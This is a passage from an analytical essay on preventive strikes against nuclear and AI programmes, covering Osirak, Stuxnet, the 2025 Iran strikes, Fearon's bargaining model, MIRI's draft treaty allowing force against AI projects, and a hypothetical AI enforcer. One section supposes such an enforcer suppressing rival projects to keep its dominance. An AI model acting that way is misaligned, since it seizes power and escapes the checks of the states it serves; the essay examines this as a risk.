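A government can correctly identify an emerging threat but misjudge how a strike would affect it. Bombs destroy buildings and machines, but most of the scientists usually survive, and so does the government that employs them. That government may give up on the weapon, or it may spend more and hide the work better. A strike may also lead other states that expect to be attacked in a few years to attack first.

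### Iraq after the raid on Osirak

Supporters of preventive strikes often cite Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq nuclear reactor. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid achieved much less than Cheney believed.

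Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb. In 1975 he called the purchase of the French reactors "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". But Osirak was a poor way to get one. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make 1 kilogram a year, while Iraq estimated 2, France 4 and Israel 8. The CIA thought that a uranium blanket, of the kind Eklund said inspectors would notice, could raise yearly output from 1 kilogram to 10. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, at a site where French technicians worked every day. If France had noticed, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

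After the raid, Saddam tried much harder to build a nuclear weapon. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition, and told him to build one in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come partly from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar", so they are less certain than the growth itself.

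Iraq also became much better at hiding its nuclear work. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the work continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught Iraqi engineers to disperse and disguise their factories, and to give new buildings walls that would blow away in an attack and leave the frame standing.

American analysts had foreseen some of this. In an August 1981 assessment, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the State Department judged that the raid had set Iraq back "temporarily" but might have increased its interest in nuclear weapons. The Iraq Survey Group similarly concluded in its 2004 final report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), that losing the reactor had "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program".

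The best defence of the raid is that it delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Jeremy Tamsett, cited by Reiter, points out that Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved very difficult, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, thinks the delay was just long enough, because the war and the inspections that followed ended the programme for good.

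Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than most experts estimated. Iraq also had problems that would have delayed either a plutonium or a uranium bomb, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. And its enrichment effort was making progress. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that without the war Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

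Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and partly agrees with both sides. She finds that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced it onto a slower and harder technical route. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes her description of Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized", and adds that the later programme advanced only fitfully until 1987. Braut-Hegghammer still concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the raid.

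Hamza, however, said that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. If Hamza was right, the raid did not create Saddam's determination, though it may have strengthened it. The long war with Iran might also have led Iraq to spend more on weapons even without the raid. It is therefore hard to say whether the raid sped up or delayed an Iraqi bomb. There is much stronger evidence that it made the programme harder to detect. The war Saddam caused by invading Kuwait eventually interrupted the programme, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled it, but Israel could not have counted on the war or the inspections in 1981.

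### The wider record

There are few other cases to learn from. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme: the sabotage of a Norwegian plant in 1942 and 1943 to keep heavy water from Germany, the raid on Osirak, and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. Other attacks on nuclear sites took place during wider wars. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* adds cases in which governments considered bombing a nuclear facility but did not.

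Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps used both kinds of case in a 2010 statistical study covering 1941 to 2000. They found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. Expected success mattered less than one might think. It is harder to measure what strikes achieve because the countries that get bombed have violent relations with their neighbours, and so would probably have wanted nuclear weapons more than most countries even if nobody had attacked them.

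A second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examined what happened to nuclear programmes after they were attacked. It concluded that peacetime attacks had caused at least a limited delay, but that later attackers would find it hard to repeat those successes. This is compatible with the evidence from Iraq, where one route to a bomb closed but another opened.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center brief that the result of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that starting again would cost too much, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly. It has invested a great deal, employs powerful people who want the work to continue, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Countries in between may go either way.

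She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and three cases are too few to test it. Syria fits the hypothesis. It had depended on North Korean help and is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway. If the hypothesis is right, strikes work best on programmes that have barely started, but those programmes may never produce a weapon even without a strike.

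Sabotage by computer has had similar results. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing the speed at which they spun. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group in Washington, estimated that the worm might have broken about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Ivanka Barzashka, who studied the inspectors' figures in 2013, argued that the worm might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. Stuxnet could have caused some delay, since Iran might have produced more uranium without it. But it did not stop enrichment, even though it took Iran completely by surprise.

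### Iran after the strikes

In early 2025, US intelligence agencies reported that Iran could turn some of its uranium into weapons-grade material within days, but that it would need at least a year to fit a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build one. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA. That would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

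On 22 June American aircraft dropped bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. At Isfahan the United States used missiles that could damage only the surface, reportedly because the site was too deep even for its largest bombs. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Other assessments found heavy damage that Iran might repair within months.

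This disagreement was mostly about buildings and centrifuges, but the uranium mattered at least as much. Trucks can carry 440 kilograms of it, and a state that still has it can resume work in a small hidden plant. Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants regularly. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency in July 2025, and that November the agency told its member governments that it had not been able to check the stock for five months. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but they also deprived other countries of most of what they knew about its uranium.

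When the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, it told the Security Council that Iran had been rebuilding its nuclear programme. If so, the first strikes had delayed the programme by about eight months; otherwise, the second strikes hit a programme that the first had largely stopped. More bombing could destroy more machinery, but accounting for the uranium requires inspecting it, with either Iran's agreement or troops on the ground.

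Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacking a country like Iran might backfire, because it could already enrich uranium but its leaders did not seem to have agreed on building a weapon. Outsiders may not learn for some time whether the strikes changed the leaders' minds. Saddam decided to seek a nuclear weapon in 1981, and inspectors did not see the results until ten years later, after the Gulf War.

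### What a strike would do to an AI project

Advanced AI chips, like the Osirak reactor, come from few suppliers, and those suppliers may refuse to replace them, as France did. The rest of an AI project is much harder to destroy, because developers can restore a saved model, as Abecassis noted, and will remember which methods worked.

Suppose a strike destroys half of a project's chips, which take two years to replace, and each year better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. After one year, the surviving chips could do what all of the chips could do before the strike, so the attack would have delayed the project by about one year, not two. That could still matter a great deal if a lead of a few months is decisive, as supporters of MAIM fear. It would matter less if rivals used the year to race ahead and made the target more determined to catch up.

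If Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis applies to AI, a strike would do the most damage to the AI programme of a small country that imported all its chips and had few experts. The United States and China, by contrast, have thousands of researchers, large companies that want the work to continue, and governments that would see an attack as proof that they needed better AI. Either country would also have more reason to hide whatever survived the strike.

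Waiting is also dangerous, because a state could copy a superintelligent system more easily than it could rebuild a reactor. But the argument for acting early is strongest if the strike is decisive, and nothing in the nuclear record suggests that one attack on a mature programme would be. An attacker should expect to need further strikes against a state that has learned from the first. The Belfer Center brief asks of the time that strikes gain, "but to what end?" A delay is most useful to a government that already has a plan for using it, such as an offer of inspections that both sides could accept.

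### Why a declining state might attack

The prospect of a dangerous new capability can also cause a war before the capability exists. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to be generous later.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, such as control of a disputed region. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂ later, and fighting reduces its gains by *c*. The declining state gives weight *d* to the future and 1 − *d* to the present.

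If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p*₁ − *c*. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in the present period is everything, which is worth 1 − *d*. But once the balance has shifted, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting at that point, *p*₂ − *c*. The declining state therefore attacks if

*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*).

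Let *p*₁ = 0.7, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, so that attacking now is worth 0.6 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so it attacks. If its chance will stay at 0.7, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the two states can agree on a division.

Neither state in this example misjudges the other or likes fighting. The rising state would promise a fair share forever to avoid a war. But both know it would have a strong incentive to break the promise once it was strong enough.

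The speed of the change matters as much as its size. With these numbers, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to drop below about 0.66 in the next period. But if the same fall from 0.7 to 0.2 takes twenty periods, with a loss of 0.025 in each, the state always does better by waiting, because a small concession now makes up for the next period's loss. So it matters a great deal whether superintelligence would arrive in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, or in one sudden jump.

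The damage from war also matters. The rising state cannot offer less than nothing, so in this example waiting is always worth at least 0.1 to the declining state. If fighting would do the declining state 0.6 or more in damage, attacking is worth at most 0.1, so the state has nothing to gain from war however weak it expects to become.

### Build-ups that rivals cannot see

In Fearon's model the shift in power simply happens, but in practice governments often choose to build the weapons that cause it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2014 that this choice should avert many preventive wars, because a state does better not to start a build-up that a rival can see and would attack to stop.

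With the same numbers, a state that builds nothing keeps 0.4, because its rival will accept 0.6. If it builds in plain view, its rival attacks, and it can expect only its 0.3 chance of winning minus its own cost of fighting, which leaves 0.2 if that cost is also 0.1. It therefore builds nothing, and there is no war.

If the state can build in secret, however, it may end up with 0.9, since its rival will later have to settle for 0.1. The rival knows how tempting this is. Debs and Monteiro conclude that preventive wars happen when states cannot observe one another's programmes well enough, and that some of these wars will be mistakes. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

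Even a small suspicion can make attacking worthwhile. In the example, the rival does better to attack if it thinks there is more than about a 9 per cent chance that a secret build-up will cut its own chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2. An innocent state could not prevent this even by giving up everything it had for one period, because its rival fears what comes afterwards. The threshold rises with the cost of war, to about 17 per cent if *c* is 0.3 and 44 per cent if *c* is 0.5. If *c* is 0.6 or more, no amount of suspicion makes attacking worthwhile.

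Although the exact percentages depend on invented numbers, the pattern is relevant to AI, where rivals can count chips but can't easily tell what a company's researchers have discovered. It also shows a drawback of strikes that supporters rarely consider. Inspections directly reduce suspicion, so an attack that leads the target to expel inspectors, or to partly break with the IAEA as Iran did in 2025, leaves everyone more suspicious than before.

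### Would AI shift the balance that far?

Fearon later considered whether AI could cause such a shift. He thinks even a very capable AI is unlikely to let its owner conquer a country that has nuclear weapons. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and they would still do so if AI made the American economy ten times larger.

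To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable almost all of the defender's weapons at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. If the attack took 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Smuggling bombs would be a terrifying way to restore deterrence, and Fearon accepts that such countermeasures could themselves be dangerous.

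In terms of his earlier model, Fearon is arguing that a nuclear power's chance of surviving would not fall much, and that attacking another nuclear power would be too damaging to the attacker. Both are reasons not to start a preventive war. The argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, or to interests that a nuclear power would not risk its cities for. Fearon expects AI to help states seize or hold territory of that kind.

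He also refuses to consider an AI that can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could guard against it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less willing to set limits, suggesting that people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning about overconfidence, but a government cannot base a decision to go to war on it. If superintelligence is that unpredictable, a government also cannot know that a strike would make the world safer.

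Rendall and colleagues nevertheless give reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

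The first of these reasons is getting weaker. The same paper quotes President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a US congressional commission that recommended a national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach human-level AI first. Officials in Beijing who take such statements literally would have less reason to consider superintelligence fiction. Rendall and colleagues also recall that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They add that an AI race could make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

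Other researchers at RAND reach gloomier conclusions with formal models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In this model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each chooses sabotage, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. The sabotage result follows largely from the choice of game, so it shows what could happen if governments saw the race that way, not that they do. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to terrorists, could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

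### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that governments will act on what they believe about AI, true or not. Leaders who wrongly think a rival is about to become invincible may attack just as readily as leaders who are right. Mueller sorts the ways to dissuade them into three groups. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that the result of the race would be tolerable.

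The first two work less well against small attacks than large ones. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and the risk of retaliation would be enormous. A hacker or a corrupt employee, however, might do some damage at almost no cost and never be caught. In Fearon's model, the cost of war keeps a worried state from attacking, so covert sabotage is tempting because it seems to offer a way to attack without that cost. But the victim might trace the sabotage and respond with something much worse.

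Mueller adds that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy them, and try to put them to use faster than the Americans do. In that case, a strike on American laboratories would destroy research that China hoped to use.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) concentrate on how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. A simple promise would face Fearon's commitment problem, because the gains from breaking it might be enormous. The government could put its reputation at stake by making the promise publicly, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy.

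A second difficulty is that governments change. An adversary might believe that today's president is sincere but still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would affect anyone's intentions. Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make it difficult or impossible for the United States to break its word. These range from writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow to building hardware that would keep the systems from having certain abilities. The strongest versions depend on technology that does not exist yet.

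Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure an adversary that was sure the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But real adversaries may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that it would use it against them. Suppose an adversary puts the chance of the first at 50 per cent, and the chance of each of the others at 50 per cent if the one before it is true. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). That is above the threshold of about 9 per cent at which an attack became worthwhile in the example where the adversary would lose little by going to war. If American restraint lowered the third estimate to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 7.5 per cent and the adversary would do better to wait.

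Reassurance can therefore help even if the adversary only partly believes it. It may also need to last only until the adversary catches up. Where war would be very destructive, as between nuclear powers, the adversary could doubt American intentions much more before an attack made sense.

Leaving data centres exposed might reassure rivals, but it would make a surprise attack easier. Mueller would start with measures that avoid this trade-off, such as spreading out computing power, getting better at tracing covert attacks, and talking to China about shared risks. He also advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military benefits of its AI. That may be the hardest advice to follow, because AI companies influence expectations of the technology much more than the US government does, and bold predictions help them raise money.

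## When a global AI enforcer could act against a rival AI project

Reassurance requires a government to trust its rivals' restraint. Governments could instead agree on limits to AI development and give someone the power to enforce them, and an AI system might one day do part of the enforcement. Such an AI enforcer is hypothetical, but MIRI's researchers have drafted something close to a mandate for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Article XII of the draft treaty sets out when members may use force against a project that breaks the limits.

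### The training limits

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23. Members must also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

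The two kinds of limit work together. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. Someone with a single unmonitored cluster of that size could break the monitoring rule, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts.

These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same computing power.

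A project could therefore break the ban while building something weaker than models already in public use, so a breach is weak evidence that anyone is close to superintelligence. To address this, the draft provides that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The same presumption would apply to a university that exceeded the limits by accident and to a secret military programme. The head of the coalition's technical body could also change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk, so a lawful project might become unlawful overnight.

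### What Article XII permits

Under Article XII, a member may act on "credible evidence" that any state or other actor is carrying out, or "imminently intends" to carry out, prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. Imminence here refers to the start of a prohibited project, rather than to an attack as in the *Caroline* test, so a member could in principle bomb a data centre before any training had begun there. The draft does not specify how strong the evidence must be, and because of the presumption, the member need only show that someone is breaking the limits, not why.

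The draft treats what it calls Protective Actions as a last resort. Members should first try sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but they may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That phrase could cover almost any fast-moving AI project. To make waiting easier, the draft sets short deadlines for resolving disputes. An accused member must explain itself within five days and open a suspected site within 24 hours if the coalition's Executive Council calls for an inspection.

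Permitted measures range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use them to take territory or overthrow a government. Members must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This standard is weaker than the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, regardless of mission requirements. A treaty between some states could not lower the law of war's standard.

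The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. This is more than a typical Article 51 letter includes. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the acting state decides that the danger has passed. The target therefore has a way to end the attack, which Iran did not have under the American theory of an ongoing conflict.

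Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the council can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the council's founding members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. A version of *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also have the council report to a conference of all members, and such a report could embarrass a great power but not overrule it.

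### Whether the mandate is lawful

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence against superintelligence "may require pre-emptive actions". But training a model is not an armed attack, and a treaty's members cannot redefine it as one for states that have not joined.

Scher and colleagues list several precedents, including Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that governments are willing to attack dangerous programmes, but they don't establish that the law allows it. The draft also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but that chapter gives the power to use force to the Security Council, not to any state with credible evidence.

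Between members, the better legal basis is advance consent, despite doubts about whether states can give it by treaty and whether they can withdraw it. The draft lets a member leave with twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions. The draft cites the precedent of North Korea, which faced UN sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed those sanctions and did not need North Korea's consent.

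Article XII is also written to cover states that never joined. MIRI's practical reason is that a single reckless project anywhere could kill everyone, and that a partial halt would slow down only the cautious. That explains why a coalition would want to stop outsiders, but it does not create a right to bomb them. An outsider that was attacked could lawfully defend itself and ask others for help. The members' promise in Article XII not to treat a Protective Action as aggression would not bind that outsider.

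Most of what MIRI proposes for outsiders does not require a right to strike preventively. The coalition would offer them access to its computing clusters and help with costs, ban imports of their AI services, and deny them chips. Denying chips is realistic because so few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines the factories need. Force will seldom be necessary if the controls work, because outsiders will have few chips. If someone gets around the controls by learning to train powerful models on ordinary hardware, there may be no large data centre to bomb. Force would matter most against a country that had stockpiled many chips before the controls began.

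### What standing an AI enforcer would have

Article XII gives powers to states, so an AI system would have to get its authority from them. The right of self-defence in Article 51 belongs to states, so an AI enforcer could not invoke it after an attack on its own computers, although the state hosting them perhaps could. It also could not decide for itself to protect a threatened country, because collective self-defence requires a request from the victim.

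In the simplest arrangement, the enforcer would act as a state's agent. It could then do whatever the state could lawfully do, and no more, even if many states appointed it together. The states that operated it would also answer for its mistakes, since a state is responsible for what its agencies do even when they exceed their orders.

Consent would give the enforcer a firmer basis for acting. States could install hardware that lets the enforcer pause large training runs on their territory. While a state's consent lasted, pausing a run there would not be a use of force against it. MIRI describes a modest version in which the coalition's technical body could halt a monitored run if the run's results looked alarming.

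The third possible source of authority is the Security Council, which could find that a project threatens the peace and authorise states to use an AI system against it. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, suggest that such a system might judge the seriousness of a threat better than the Council does and call for action sooner. They also ask how it would interpret vague phrases such as "all necessary means". Governments have disagreed about the meaning of that phrase since 1990, and a machine that took it literally might do far more than the Council intended.

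### Preventive policing and the danger of a monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes the best-known case for building the power to prevent catastrophes. He considers the hypothesis that technology will eventually make the destruction of civilisation very likely unless the world is governed much more tightly. He imagines, for instance, a discovery that lets anyone make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If even one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, the threat of punishment would not prevent the destruction of cities.

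Bostrom argues that two kinds of power would protect against most such dangers. The first is preventive policing, a state's ability to stop any individual or small group on its territory from carrying out a highly illegal act. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when survival is at stake. An AI enforcer would need some of both powers, because a dangerous project might belong to a company that its own government refuses to stop.

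Bostrom's picture of preventive policing is deliberately extreme. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. Monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world income. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also argues that such a system would take years to build, so it might be too late to start once the danger is visible.

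He does not say that the world should build it. He notes that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow anyone to try an alternative, which would make it a "single point of failure". The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. According to an abstract of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

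This worry is more serious with AI, because an enforcer that could stop every rival project would have the dominance that governments fear from a rival's superintelligence. It might also suppress rivals to keep that position, even without malice. If its task was to prevent any AI that could escape its control, a project to build an AI that could restrain the enforcer would count as a violation.

MIRI's draft avoids the worst of this problem because it would make the United States and China halt their own work too. But it reserves large chip clusters for members and forbids research that would undermine monitoring. An AI capable of finding and disabling secret projects worldwide might also need more training than the draft allows, in which case its makers would need an exemption for the most powerful system.

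Police forces also hold a near-monopoly on force within a country, and people accept it because courts and elections can restrain them. Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard for surveillance systems, which would work only if several independent parties each gave permission. An AI enforcer could similarly require permission from rival governments. That would make it hard for Washington to turn the enforcer on Beijing, but it would not protect a third country whose project both disliked.

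### How well machines judge the need for force

Grimal and Pollard argue that AI could make some early strikes lawful. Suppose that in 2021 an AI system predicts an attack in 2029. Under today's law, eight years would leave plenty of time for alternatives to force. Grimal and Pollard would instead judge necessity by the circumstances expected in 2029. If the system had worked through every possible move, as a chess program does, it could show that force would be the last resort by then, and so could justify a strike in 2021.

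The proposed system would first have to verify a grave and credible threat, then test whether force was a last resort, and finally check that the target was military, that civilian harm would not be excessive and that the damage could be repaired afterwards. The paper applies these tests to an invented island, Europa, whose nuclear-armed enemy has been building up its forces for 15 years and is massing troops nearby. It concludes that Europa could not attack under present law. It would let Europa's AI spread information meant to provoke others into using force against the enemy, and it leaves open whether the AI should also be able to order a direct strike.

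Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, replies that this mistakes a statistical forecast for certainty. Politics lacks the two players and fixed rules of chess. Even a certain forecast would not be enough, because the state would still have to show that no peaceful means could avert the attack, which is harder the further in the future the attack is.

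Roscini's reply is right but can go further. If a strike today would prevent the attack in 2029, the attack is not inevitable, and a treaty, a concession or a change of government might prevent it too. A system that could foresee every outcome could also predict which of these would work. Better forecasting should therefore make it harder to justify using force years in advance.

Roscini thinks AI could help a government that is considering self-defence. It could simulate alternatives to force, suggest more precise targets and estimate harm to civilians. But words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" are hard to turn into code. States have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and in very different circumstances, so a system has little data to learn from. It might also lack the caution of the Soviet submarine officer who refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962 while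 American depth charges exploded around the submarine.

An AI enforcer could also make mistakes or be deceived. Roscini cites reports that Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases during testing. An enemy can feed such a system false data, so a hidden AI project might disguise itself or plant evidence against a competitor.

### An experiment on how language models choose war

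In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested what makes a language model more willing to use force. He wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war against a country suspected of rebuilding banned weapons and a war to keep a neighbour out of a rival alliance. Each scenario had seven facts with two possible values, such as public support of 25 or 65 per cent, which made 128 versions of each scenario. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 times per version whether it would order the intervention, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 64,000 answers.

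The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. The table shows how much each fact changed the score.

| Fact in the scenario | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| High public support at home | +25.6 |
| High chance of victory | +22.9 |
| Window of opportunity closing | +1.1 |
| Many civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Severe economic damage | −6.5 |
| Many military deaths | −7.6 |
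| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |

Public support and the prospect of an easy victory had the most influence, but they have little to do with whether force is lawful. A popular war can be unnecessary, and an easy victory does not show that an attack was coming. The small effect of civilian deaths is less damning than it looks, because the choice was between at most 5,000 deaths and at least 10,000, so even the better option involved many deaths. The experiment also did not vary whether peaceful alternatives remained, so it tested political prudence more than legal judgement.

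Chupilkin then ran the scenario about the rival alliance on four other models. The results differed in some respects, although Chupilkin called them "remarkably consistent". The average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window of opportunity, the central consideration in the last-chance standard, slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's score but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 19 points, more than any other fact did. Two enforcers built on different models might therefore reach different conclusions about war from the same evidence.

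All five models are now old, and newer ones may reason better, so these results are no basis for predicting how a 2026 system would choose. But the experiment does show that a model can give great weight to a fact when its owners did not intend it to, which is a good argument for testing any enforcer this way before trusting it.

### Three projects under the five views

The first project belongs to a company in a member state. The company is using 3,300 H100 chips in a monitored building, without approval, for a three-week run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the limit. It says it is designing medicines, and its government is slow to intervene.

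The second is a secret project in a country that never joined the agreement. The country has put 50,000 advanced chips underground and refuses inspections. Foreign intelligence services suspect that its AI systems are designing their own successors. Its leaders have threatened a neighbour in the past, but nobody has found a plan to attack.

The third project is an AI adviser that a member state is developing lawfully and within every limit. It puts duties to the community above individual liberty. The enforcer predicts that hundreds of millions of people will rely on the adviser and that the values of the enforcer's founders will lose influence.

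The table shows when each view would allow force if the target state does not consent.

| View | Member's run over the limit | Outsider's secret project | Lawful project with different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after an armed attack | No | No | No |
| Against an imminent attack | No | Only with evidence of an attack about to begin | No |
| At the last chance to defend | No | Only if its owner is committed to attack | No |
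| Against a growing capability | Hardly, as the capability is modest | Yes, if it is grave and in hostile hands | Perhaps, if "hostile" includes rival values |
| Only with collective authority | If the Security Council authorises it | If the Security Council authorises it | In theory, but very hard to justify |

In the first case, even people who fear superintelligence would find force hard to defend. The model would be weaker than many that already exist, and the building is under inspection. If the member state had agreed to a remote switch, the enforcer could pause the run while inspectors checked whether the company was telling the truth. Article XII might still permit an air strike, because the run counts as an attempt at superintelligence under the presumption, and three weeks could count as time-sensitive.

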